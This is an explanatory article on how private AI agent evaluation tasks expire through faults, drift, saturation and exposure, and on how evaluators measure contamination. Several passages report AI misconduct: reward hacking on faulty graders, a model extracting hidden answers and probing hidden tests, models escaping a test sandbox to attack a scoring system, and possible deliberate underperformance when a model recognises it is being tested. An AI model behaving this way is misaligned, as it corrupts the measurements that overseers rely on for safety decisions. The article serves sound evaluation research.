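# Shelf life and replacement cost of private agent evaluation tasks

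## What is a private agent task, and what does it mean for one to expire?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides on the next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until it submits an answer. Evaluators test an agent by giving it a complete piece of work and checking the outcome. A private agent task is a test whose instructions, files, grader and solution are all unpublished. Independent evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute hold collections of them. A task's custodian is the organisation that holds it and decides who may run it, on which models and how often.

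Many frontier developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards their systems need (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A task can support such decisions only during its useful life, which runs from its first use until its result no longer supports the conclusion for which its author built it. After that, the custodian has to repair it, replace it or do without it.

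### The parts of a task

In an invented task called freight billing, a small shipping firm's billing program has begun to overcharge customers. In two short paragraphs of instructions, the author asks the agent to repair the program so that it computes the right charge for every shipment, using the tariffs on a port authority's website. The environment is a container (a self-contained copy of a Linux machine) with the program's source code, its logs and a database of 4,000 shipments. The agent's tools are a command line and web access to that site only. The grader is a program that runs the repaired code on 500 shipments the agent has never seen and records a pass if at least 495 charges are right to the cent. The author also keeps a reference solution, a working repair that proves the task can be solved.

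Tasks in real benchmarks have much the same parts. In *SkillsBench* (2026), every task needs an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier, and the maintainers accept a task only once the reference solution passes the verifier every time. METR's *Specification*, a page of guidance for task authors, adds an outline of the steps, the likely bottlenecks, and an estimate of the time and money a human would need.

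The instructions are often the smallest part of an agent task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must install Windows XP inside an emulated computer. The instructions fit in a few lines, but the grader searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 system files, compares a screenshot with reference images of the login screen, and looks for a picture file that exists only if the setup scripts ran properly. A task's author can therefore make mistakes in many parts besides the instructions, and those parts can also leak.

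A task also has a human baseline, which is a timed and scored attempt by a qualified person (a baseliner) under conditions like the agent's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual arrangement. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and resources as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the code. Suppose four engineers try the freight billing task. Three succeed, in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and the fourth gives up after 10. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, here the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9, so freight billing is a six-hour task.

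### Degrees of privacy

If someone posted the freight billing task online with its solution, a developer might collect the page as training data, and a later model could reproduce the repair from memory. Passing the task would then be weak evidence that the model can debug an unfamiliar billing program. *AgentFairBench* (2026) explains that it holds back part of its benchmark because scores eventually measure memorization once the answers are public. In its *Task template*, a starter kit for task authors, METR asks them to keep the code in a private repository for the same reason.

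"Private" covers a range of arrangements. The most private tasks are finished ones that the custodian holds in reserve and has not yet run on any outside model. Once a custodian runs a task on someone else's servers, its secrecy depends on what data the operator keeps. For open models, METR looks for a hosting company that supports zero data retention, which means that the company stores no copy of the exchange. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) similarly rules out running the private test where an operator cannot give an adequate guarantee, and it releases only aggregate scores from the private set.

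Some tasks are less private, with a public pattern and secret details. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has public task families, groups of tasks that share a setting or method but differ in details, and generates fresh cases from a private seed, a secret number that fixes the random choices. A developer cannot see the next case but can practise on the family. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, published 500 tasks with worked solutions and held back another 500. Many of the hidden tasks probably have a public counterpart, a published problem similar enough that practising on it helps. Anyone can download the least private tasks, which sometimes come with a request not to train on them.

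About 15% of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's own suite are public, according to a March 2026 METR analysis that counted a task as private if neither its prompt nor its solution was available to the public. The public tasks are 28 of the 157 in its main software collection, all five of its long machine-learning research tasks, and one of its 66 very short tasks. METR's definition considers only publication, so a task that METR has run on thirty models is as private as one it has never run on any. That difference matters a lot to a custodian deciding how far to trust a score.

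### The 50% time horizon

Human times allow evaluators to express a model's ability in hours. The 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced, is the human completion time of tasks at which an agent should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty and has no direct connection with how long the agent itself works. The formula is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

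Here p is the probability that the agent passes, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that governs how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each agent from its passes and failures across the whole suite. With natural logarithms, the same relation is easier to handle as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An agent with a horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1 has odds of 3 to 6 on freight billing, where t is 6 hours, so it passes one time in three. METR also gives the conversion to other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 45 minutes for this agent.

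The formula also shows how a task ages as models improve. With a slope of 1, the pass rate on freight billing is 20% for a model with a horizon of 1.5 hours, 50% at 6 hours and 80% at 24 hours. The horizon must therefore grow by a factor of 16, or four doublings, for the pass rate to rise from 20% to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. With a slope of 0.77, the factor is 36, or a little over five doublings.

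These are averages over many tasks, and a single task can lie far from the curve. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but when METR tested it on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed around a third of them, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Human time is also only a rough measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The calculation also leaves out failed human attempts, such as that of the engineer who gave up on freight billing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included them and got horizons 28 to 47% higher, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of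 the analysis. The pace of the trend is therefore more certain than any one model's horizon.

### Useful for what?

Whether a task has expired depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude from it. To rank models, an evaluator needs tasks that some of them pass and others fail. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a similar point about whole benchmarks. Two models that both score 0%, or both score 100%, look identical however much they differ, so comparison works only in the middle of the scale. If every leading model passes a freight billing task 97% of the time, the task can no longer rank them, but it may still separate small models that run on a laptop.

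Tracking a trend, by contrast, requires continuity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer available. An old task with results from several generations of models is valuable for this purpose even after the newest models pass it easily, because it lets researchers compare their scores with those of models that nobody can run again.

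Ruling out a dangerous capability is the hardest use, because the evaluator needs the model to fail a task that a model with the capability would pass. Freight billing could help show that an agent cannot do a day's debugging unaided, but not once that agent passes it reliably and honestly. Whole suites have the same limit. METR warns that its suite gives unreliable readings above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and an upper end that high rules out very little. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic fell back on asking its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate an entry-level colleague's work, and they said it could not.

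A task that has expired for these purposes can still be used to detect regressions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how capability tests with high pass rates "graduate" into regression suites, which teams run continuously and expect agents to pass nearly 100% of the time. The freight billing task, with its 97% pass rate, would suit such a suite. If a new version of the agent dropped to 70%, its developer would know that something had broken.

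### Four ways to expire

Some tasks are faulty from the first day and expire when somebody notices. Suppose the freight billing database contains a forgotten backup table with the correct charges, including those for the 500 hidden shipments. An agent that copies the table passes without repairing anything, which evaluators call reward hacking, and the model looks more capable than it is. Or suppose the grader expects the repaired program in a folder that the instructions never mention, so a sound repair fails. This second fault is more dangerous for anybody trying to rule out a capability, because it hides one the model has. Such faults can lower scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, before a researcher at Anthropic found problems that included a grader rejecting 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After repairs, and with less restrictive software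 around the model, the score was 95%.

Faults of this sort are common. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks that found over 15% of tasks were open to reward hacking. For a mostly private suite, the best evidence is the changes METR made to its own tasks. Between the original suite and version 1.1, METR removed 15 of 170 tasks and updated 53, or two in five altogether, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to hack. However, 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of human time. Keeping tasks private probably slows the discovery of faults, since outsiders cannot report bugs in tasks they haven't seen.

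Drift is a change in the task's surroundings. If the port authority raises its tariffs in January, the grader still holds last year's charges, and an agent that reads the site correctly will fail. If the authority moves the tariffs behind a search form, the answer stays the same but the six-hour baseline no longer reflects the work required. Anthropic notes that the right answer to a research task shifts as the reference material changes. Few measurements of drift on private tasks exist, and the closest comes from a change of test software. METR ran the same tasks on its old system and on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, and two of five models scored significantly higher on the old one. A custodian can prevent much drift by storing a frozen copy of the website inside the environment, though this makes the task somewhat less realistic.

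A suite is saturated when the best models pass so many of its tasks that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability, even though the tasks themselves are intact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The only remedy for saturation is to add harder tasks, which for METR has meant longer ones.

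The remaining way a task can expire is through exposure, which is any event that may give a model or its developer information about the task before or during the test. Publication is the obvious case, but an ordinary test run can also expose a task, because the custodian has to send the instructions to the model. If an agent has seen the freight billing task before and still fails it, that is fairly good evidence that it cannot do the work. A pass is no longer good evidence of skill, because the results table doesn't show whether the agent passed from memory. Exposure is also specific to particular models. The freight billing task may have expired for a developer whose servers kept a log of the run, yet still be fully usable for a competitor that has never received it.

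## How can a model learn about a task that was never published?

Leaving a task unpublished stops web crawlers from collecting it, but the answer can still reach a model in other ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes, sorted by the defence each one gets past, and withholding the task closes only the first. First, the test item itself may enter the training data. Second, the training data may include the document the author used to write the task. Third, it may include later news that settles the question. Fourth, it may contain so many tasks of the same pattern that the model no longer needs the reasoning the author wanted to test. Fifth, an agent may find the answer while the test is running.

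Researchers have measured web search during tests in some detail, though on public benchmarks. Custodians worry a great deal that developers will train on private tasks they receive during evaluations, but there seems to be no published case of this.

### Transcripts on the developer's servers

If a custodian ran the freight billing task on a hosted model, the model's developer would receive the instructions, any source code and logs the agent opened, and the agent's repair. It would not receive the grader or the reference solution unless the agent came across them. Even without them, the developer would have a solution if any repair passed, and a competent engineer could often find the passing repairs by testing them. METR typically runs each of its roughly 230 tasks eight times, so evaluating one hosted model puts about 1,800 transcripts on the developer's servers.

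Whether a developer keeps the private tasks run on its model depends on its agreement with the evaluator. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the version that displayed its reasoning came without zero data retention, so OpenAI could store the tasks run on it. The exposure may have been small, because METR reports analysing that reasoning only on RE-Bench, its public set of long machine-learning research tasks, and on two sets of scenarios that test for misbehaviour. But METR hopes to read the reasoning across its whole main evaluation in future, which under the same terms would put its private tasks in OpenAI's logs. A custodian may therefore have to choose between seeing how a model reasons and keeping the tasks away from the model's developer.

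Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, use the term "process leakage" for the reuse of evaluation logs in training. They name it as a risk for companies that test agents on their own closed systems, but report no instance of it. This is only mildly reassuring, since outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The leak could also be accidental, for example if an engineer added a month of logs to a training set without knowing that some came from an evaluator.

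### Authors and baseliners

A task's author knows everything about it, including the grader. A baseliner sees the instructions and files and, if successful, also knows a solution. The critic Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at METR's main collection, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), or about three attempts for each of the 189 tasks. METR recruited these engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Some of them, or their colleagues, probably work for AI developers or write training tasks for them.

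*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) is by abstractapplic, a pseudonymous author who wrote one HCAST task, which METR classed as fully private. abstractapplic also had to recruit a playtester, so at least one person METR had not chosen knew the task too. abstractapplic could have reused the task's ideas elsewhere, or shared a solution that someone else then summarised online, and it is hard to see how METR would have found out. abstractapplic did neither, and was objecting to how much METR took on trust. The account is good evidence that a control was missing, but it does not show that anyone has exploited the gap.

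### Descriptions and excerpts

Custodians also reveal information about their tasks themselves, because readers need to know what a score means. METR's paper on HCAST describes every task in an appendix. Witkin confirmed 35 of the 46 task families in the original time-horizon suite from METR's code repository. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mentions two tasks that appear to be private and would take a programmer over 20 hours, one of which involves a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze.

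The descriptions reveal only a task's topic. A developer cannot look up answers in them but can write practice tasks on the same subjects, and because there are so few tasks, even a modest effort might be worthwhile. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range the best models were working through in 2025. No published evidence shows that a developer has used the descriptions this way.

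An excerpt from a transcript can reveal much more. METR printed a passage from a programming task to illustrate odd language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. In it, the model writes that 76 of its 117 problems come with a known solution in Rust, and it considers using those without checking them first. A reader learns what the data contains and sees a promising shortcut. The task was from RE-Bench and already public, so printing the passage did no harm, but a passage of the same length from a private task could have spoiled that task.

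### Public problems behind private tasks

Authors often adapt a private task from something public, such as a competition puzzle or a known bug, because this saves work and provides a solution that is known to be right. But a model can learn that solution from the public source before the private task is even written. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark whose authors wrote the questions from published case reports. A model may have read every one of those reports, even though the questions are secret.

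A solution can also become public later, even if the custodian never releases it. Suppose the freight billing bug came from an open-source program, and its maintainers fix it next spring. The training data of any model trained after that may include the fix.

HCAST is the best-documented example because METR gave each task a privacy label. The post by abstractapplic explains the labels. In a reply, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper, reported how many tasks had each label in the suite METR used for its 2025 trend.

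| HCAST label | Meaning | Tasks | Share of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task | 32 | 35% |
| Public problem | The problem is online but the solution is not | 22 | 24% |
| Public solution | The problem and solution are both online | 17 | 19% |
| Easy to memorize | The solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorize | 18 | 20% |

Two more tasks are labeled "semi-private", so only about a third of the HCAST tasks behind the trend were fully private, and 38% of them had a solution online.

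Working from outside METR, Witkin found that 11 of the 35 families he could confirm had public solutions and another 10 were public problems. He concluded that almost two thirds of the tasks carried some risk of contamination, which is close to the 63% that Kwa's counts give. Witkin also argues that the public solutions are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models and would have inflated their scores unevenly. The solutions probably are in the training data, but their effect on scores is harder to establish, because a model may not be able to reproduce a solution that appeared only once among trillions of words. METR's use of a separate label for easily memorized tasks reflects the same doubt.

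METR's staff do not dispute the labels. Kwa wrote that he wished he had 170 high-quality private tasks, but there had not been time to build them. He argued that cutting the suite from 170 tasks to 32 would widen the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. Models older than GPT-4 fail all 32, so the trend would also have to rest on two years of models instead of six, which would widen the error on its slope by a further factor of about three. Together, these changes would make the error bars nearly seven times as wide. The fully private tasks are too few to show whether the others distorted the trend.

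Megan Kinniment of METR pointed out that the suite's 66 very short tasks should count as fully private, because METR created them and has not published them. With those tasks included in the private set, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with about seven in the original paper. Using only fully private HCAST tasks, abstractapplic first forecast that agents would reach month-long tasks in 2039. After adding the very short tasks, abstractapplic revised this to 2030, about half a year later than the forecast from the full suite.

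The more lasting objection is that the labels describe only what METR knows. Each label is, as abstractapplic puts it, an upper bound on how private a task is, because METR cannot rule out an undetected leak or a nearly identical task written by a stranger.

The labels also affect how to read METR's newer figure for the current suite, in which only 18% of the HCAST tasks are public, far below the 63% in Kwa's counts. METR has added tasks since then, and more of the newer ones may be private. But the two counts also seem to define "public" differently. The newer count includes only tasks whose statements and solutions are both available, so a task with a public problem and an unpublished solution would apparently count as private. Some of the other 82% may therefore have public counterparts.

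Even when a task is public, an evaluator has little ability to check whether a developer trained on it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the RE-Bench tasks that METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Anthropic said it had not. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and noted that the model was also strong on other optimisation problems.

### Paraphrases and look-alike practice

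A task can leak even if nobody copies its wording. A baseliner stuck on the freight billing task might ask on a programming forum why a tariff table returns the wrong rate for shipments that cross midnight. That question might give away the bug even though it shares no sentence with the instructions. Leaks of this kind usually reveal the topic and the key idea, but not the files or the grader.

The evidence that training on paraphrased test questions raises scores comes from public question sets. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. It then scored about as well as GPT-4, and filters that look for matching strings of words missed the rewording. Paraphrases probably help a model less on agent tasks, which are longer and have more ways to go wrong, but nobody seems to have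 tested this on private ones.

A model can also train on tasks that only resemble the private ones. Developers build or buy large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and is adjusted according to its grade. If a vendor has studied HCAST's published descriptions, some of its tasks will resemble HCAST's. They may do so even if it hasn't, since developers have commercial reasons to train models on debugging and machine-learning work. METR wrote that it expected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, to be quite similar to ones GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had trained on directly. Direct evidence about imitations of private suites is lacking.

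Such practice makes the model familiar with a setting. An older case involving hand-written software illustrates the effect. WebArena is a public benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six kinds of website. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined STeP, the agent then at the top of WebArena's leaderboard with 35.8%. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This was consistent with the developers' aim of solving known tasks, but it made the score a poor guide to how the agent would perform on an unfamiliar website. A hidden set of tasks on the same six sites would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcuts would have worked there too.

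Kapoor and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who wants to claim a more general ability needs hidden tasks that differ more from anything developers can practise on. Seven of the 17 agent benchmarks they surveyed had no hidden set and no stated plan for one. Eight of the 17 were meant to test a whole domain, such as web browsing, and only one of those eight held out entire tasks or intended to.

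It is debatable whether training on look-alike tasks should count as exposure. If a model learns to repair invoicing programs by practising on 300 broken ones, its pass on the freight billing task accurately reflects its ability to repair such programs. The pass overstates the model's ability only if the custodian takes it as evidence of debugging ability in general, which is what the custodian built the task to measure.

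### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with web access can look for the answer while it works. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination. In the mildest, the search results point to pages about the benchmark. In the next, a page contains the question or its source passage without the answer. In the worst, a page contains both the question and the answer.

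Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web over many steps, was tested on six public medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older set of examination questions, it came across the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions, or nearly a quarter. On the newer MedXpertQA, it did so for 23 of 2,450. The rate also depends on the agent. On MedQA, Tongyi found the answers to about 3% of the questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of a sample of 100.

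Agents that work through a command line also look up answers online, though apparently less often. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching for walkthroughs of Cybench, a public set of security challenges, and for the secret strings that prove a challenge has been solved. CAISI used a language model to find these cases in old evaluation logs and had people confirm each one. The searches led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the logs, and the true rate could be higher because the model may have missed some cases.

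A web search can turn up answers to adapted private tasks, which were the majority by HCAST's labels, but not to tasks written from scratch. Searching can also leak part of a task. If an agent pastes an error message from the freight billing logs into a search engine, it has shown that message to another company, whatever the model's developer has promised about data retention.

A model can also find answers inside the test environment, even if the task has been kept private. For example, a version-control history may contain the change that fixed the bug. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR counts both behaviors as cheating.

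In the most extreme case, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on what the break-in achieved. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The case shows that isolation can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test.

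### Recognising the examiner

A model may also recognise who is testing it. METR observed that GPT-5's reasoning sometimes correctly identified METR as the evaluator, according to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for the model. Three months later, METR wrote that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell fairly easily that they were on a METR task, given how METR ran its tests at the time, but it did not report a case of that model doing so. METR later reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no examples.

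None of this shows that a model had encountered a private task before. METR has published sample tasks, papers and instructions for task authors, and a model exposed to them could learn the format of the private tasks and perhaps their topics.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could still distort the result by failing on purpose, which would lower its score rather than raise it as memorization does. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none, but said it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been failing on purpose.

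### Choosing among versions by their scores

Scores can become too high even if no information about any task gets out. Suppose a developer trains 100 slightly different versions of a model, has the custodian score each one, and releases the best. The winning score tends to be too high because the best of 100 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If the developer also uses each score to decide what to try next, its choices gradually adapt to the particular tasks in the suite. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a holdout (test data kept apart from training).

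Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of versions scored. If the developer fixes all the versions before seeing any score, and the tasks are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within

e = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of that version's true pass rate, meaning its rate on all tasks of the same kind. With 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, e is 9.6 percentage points for one version and 14.4 for 100. The number of versions sits inside a logarithm, so testing more of them does little harm.

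This guarantee fails once earlier scores influence later versions. The error can then grow roughly as √(k/n), without the logarithm. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe such an attack in *The Ladder*. An attacker submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 200 yes/no questions, reverses every set that scores below half, then answers each question by majority vote among the 100. The final submission gets about 71% right, and the attacker doesn't need to read any of the questions.

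Two remedies date from 2015. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues compare each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result; otherwise, the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. The holdout then stays reliable for a number of misleading queries that grows roughly as n² instead of n, where n is the size of the holdout. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which is simpler, reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error after k submissions is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

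Neither guarantee is much use for 200 tasks. With 100 versions, the Ladder's formula gives 37 percentage points, before any constant factor. The corresponding formula for noisy answers, k^(1/4)/√n, gives 22 points. These methods suit holdouts of many thousands of items.

The likely error is far smaller than these worst cases. At a true pass rate of 50%, a score on 200 independent tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of 10 equally good versions of a model would score about 5 points above its true pass rate on average, and the best of 100 about 9. Versions of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their scores differ less by chance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figures fall to about 2 and 4 points. Similar tasks make the errors larger. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, and if each family behaved like a single task, all these errors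 would be around 1.6 times larger.

An outside evaluator rarely scores as many as 100 versions of a model. METR received two checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On November 11, OpenAI told METR which one was final. METR sent its draft report three days later, so its written results are very unlikely to have determined OpenAI's choice. The risk that scores will influence which version a developer chooses is greater when the developer can run the task suite whenever it likes.

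Experience with machine-learning competitions is also encouraging. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set throughout the contest, but a second set, used only once, decides the winner. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower in accuracy on the new set but kept almost the same order. One would expect the order to change more if the leaders had merely adapted to the old photographs.

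This may not apply well to agents. Competition test sets often have thousands of items, and a few lucky passes change the score much more on a set of 200 tasks. Kaggle entrants see only their scores, whereas a developer that keeps transcripts can read the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues add that agent developers can program what they know of a test into the agent's software, as STeP's developers did, and that a simple lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

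## How much does exposure raise scores, and how quickly?

The harm from a leak depends on how many tasks it touches and how much it helps on each. If a model has gained information about a share f of a suite's tasks, and that information lifts its pass rate on them from p to q, its score on the whole suite rises by

f × (q − p)

Suppose a custodian has 200 tasks like freight billing, and a model that would pass half of them on skill alone has seen solutions to 30. If seeing a solution lifts its pass rate on those 30 to 90%, its score rises by 0.15 × 0.4, or 6 percentage points. With a slope of 1, its apparent horizon grows by 27%. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, ordinary progress would take about a month and a half to add that much. The same leak would add only 1.5 points for a model that would pass 80% of the tasks on skill alone, because its pass rate on the 30 leaked tasks would rise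 only from 80% to 90%.

No custodian seems to have published f, p and q for private agent tasks. The closest evidence is a check METR made on its own suite in March 2026.

### METR's horizons without the public tasks

METR recalculated each model's time horizon without the 34 public tasks, 28 of them from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. If publication had inflated the scores, the horizons should have fallen. For most models the 50% horizon moved up or down by 5 to 10%, and a 10% change corresponds to about 20 days of progress. The 80% horizons moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

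Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 40%, or about three months of progress. To find the cause, METR compared it with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass.

| Public task | Collection | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
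| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning on a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Solving contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average pass rate rose from 25% to about 97%. Anthropic denied training on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's preferred explanation is that the model is really good at optimisation tasks, in which the agent keeps adjusting a solution to improve a measured result. The results in the table fit this explanation fairly well, since symbolic regression (searching for a formula that fits some data) is also a kind of optimisation, and the public research task stayed at 0%. But six tasks are too few to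 confirm it, and dropping RE-Bench removes a whole type of work from the suite along with the published solutions. A set of private optimisation tasks would be a better test.

The size of the drop also depends on the statistical method. METR tried correcting for the considerable errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. With that correction, the standard model gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks, a difference of 30%. Three other curves give differences of 23 to 29%. All of these horizons lie within the very wide confidence interval that METR already reports.

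METR's explanation for the episode is that a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* had already argued that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on a few topics, perhaps unintentionally. A custodian cannot fix this simply by discarding every doubtful task. When Kwa, replying to abstractapplic, tried a fit on only the fully private HCAST tasks, without the very short tasks or RE-Bench, the 80% confidence interval for when AI would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

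The March comparison measures only the effect of publication, and the private tasks may have been exposed in other ways, such as through logs of earlier test runs. If a developer had trained on both the published and the private tasks, both scores would be too high and the gap between them could still be small. So the 5 to 10% is not an upper bound on how much exposure has raised scores on METR's private tasks.

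### Benchmarks with a hidden half

Some newer benchmarks publish part of their tasks and hold back the rest, which allows the same comparison with larger numbers. *MCP-Atlas* split its tasks at random into public and private halves and tested 20 models on both. Nineteen did better on the public half, and the gaps ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. OpenAI's models had the largest gaps, averaging 8.4 points, against 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

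*MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps only as a reason to look closer, not as a measurement of contamination. At a pass rate of 65%, the difference between two random halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of about 3 points. All 20 models took the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be a little easier, nearly every model would do better on it. Chance differences between the halves could explain much of a 4- or 5-point gap, but they explain the extra 3 or 4 points for OpenAI's models less well. One of those models, o3 Pro, has a gap of at least 7 points even though it came out in June 2025, before the February 2026 paper that released the public half. Some difference in how OpenAI's models handle the tasks, or in how the test software handles the models, therefore seems a more likely cause than memorisation.

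A custodian can avoid some of this ambiguity by measuring the gap before publishing anything. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions about Thai law, first ran 13 models on the full benchmark and found that scores on the hidden test portion stayed within 0.07 points of scores on the whole. If a later model does much better on the published portion, an uneven split is an unlikely explanation. This precaution is sensible even for benchmarks with long-established splits, because a benchmark's official training and test portions can differ in difficulty, style or construction (*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, 2026).

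Two other comparisons found no inflation. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, three agents each attempted one public case and one newly generated case from each of 41 task families, and all three scored at least as high on the new cases. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning that combines several kinds of knowledge, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on its public and private questions. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions.

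These results are less reassuring than they look. Both benchmarks were new, so most of the models had probably finished training before the public portion appeared. On the power-systems tasks, two of the three agents scored close to perfect, leaving little room for a gap. An agent that had practised on a family would also do well on both of its cases.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The evidence of exposure is much stronger for public tasks that have been online for years. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. The original human fix, known as the gold patch, has usually been online for years.

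OpenAI used GPT-5 to find out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered about each task. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to question the other model. It could change its approach after every answer and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judging model recorded how much new information about the task had appeared. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published.

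All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one bug report, produced the exact condition that the gold patch added to Django, a widely used web framework. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another patch and quoted a code comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of the description and the fix.

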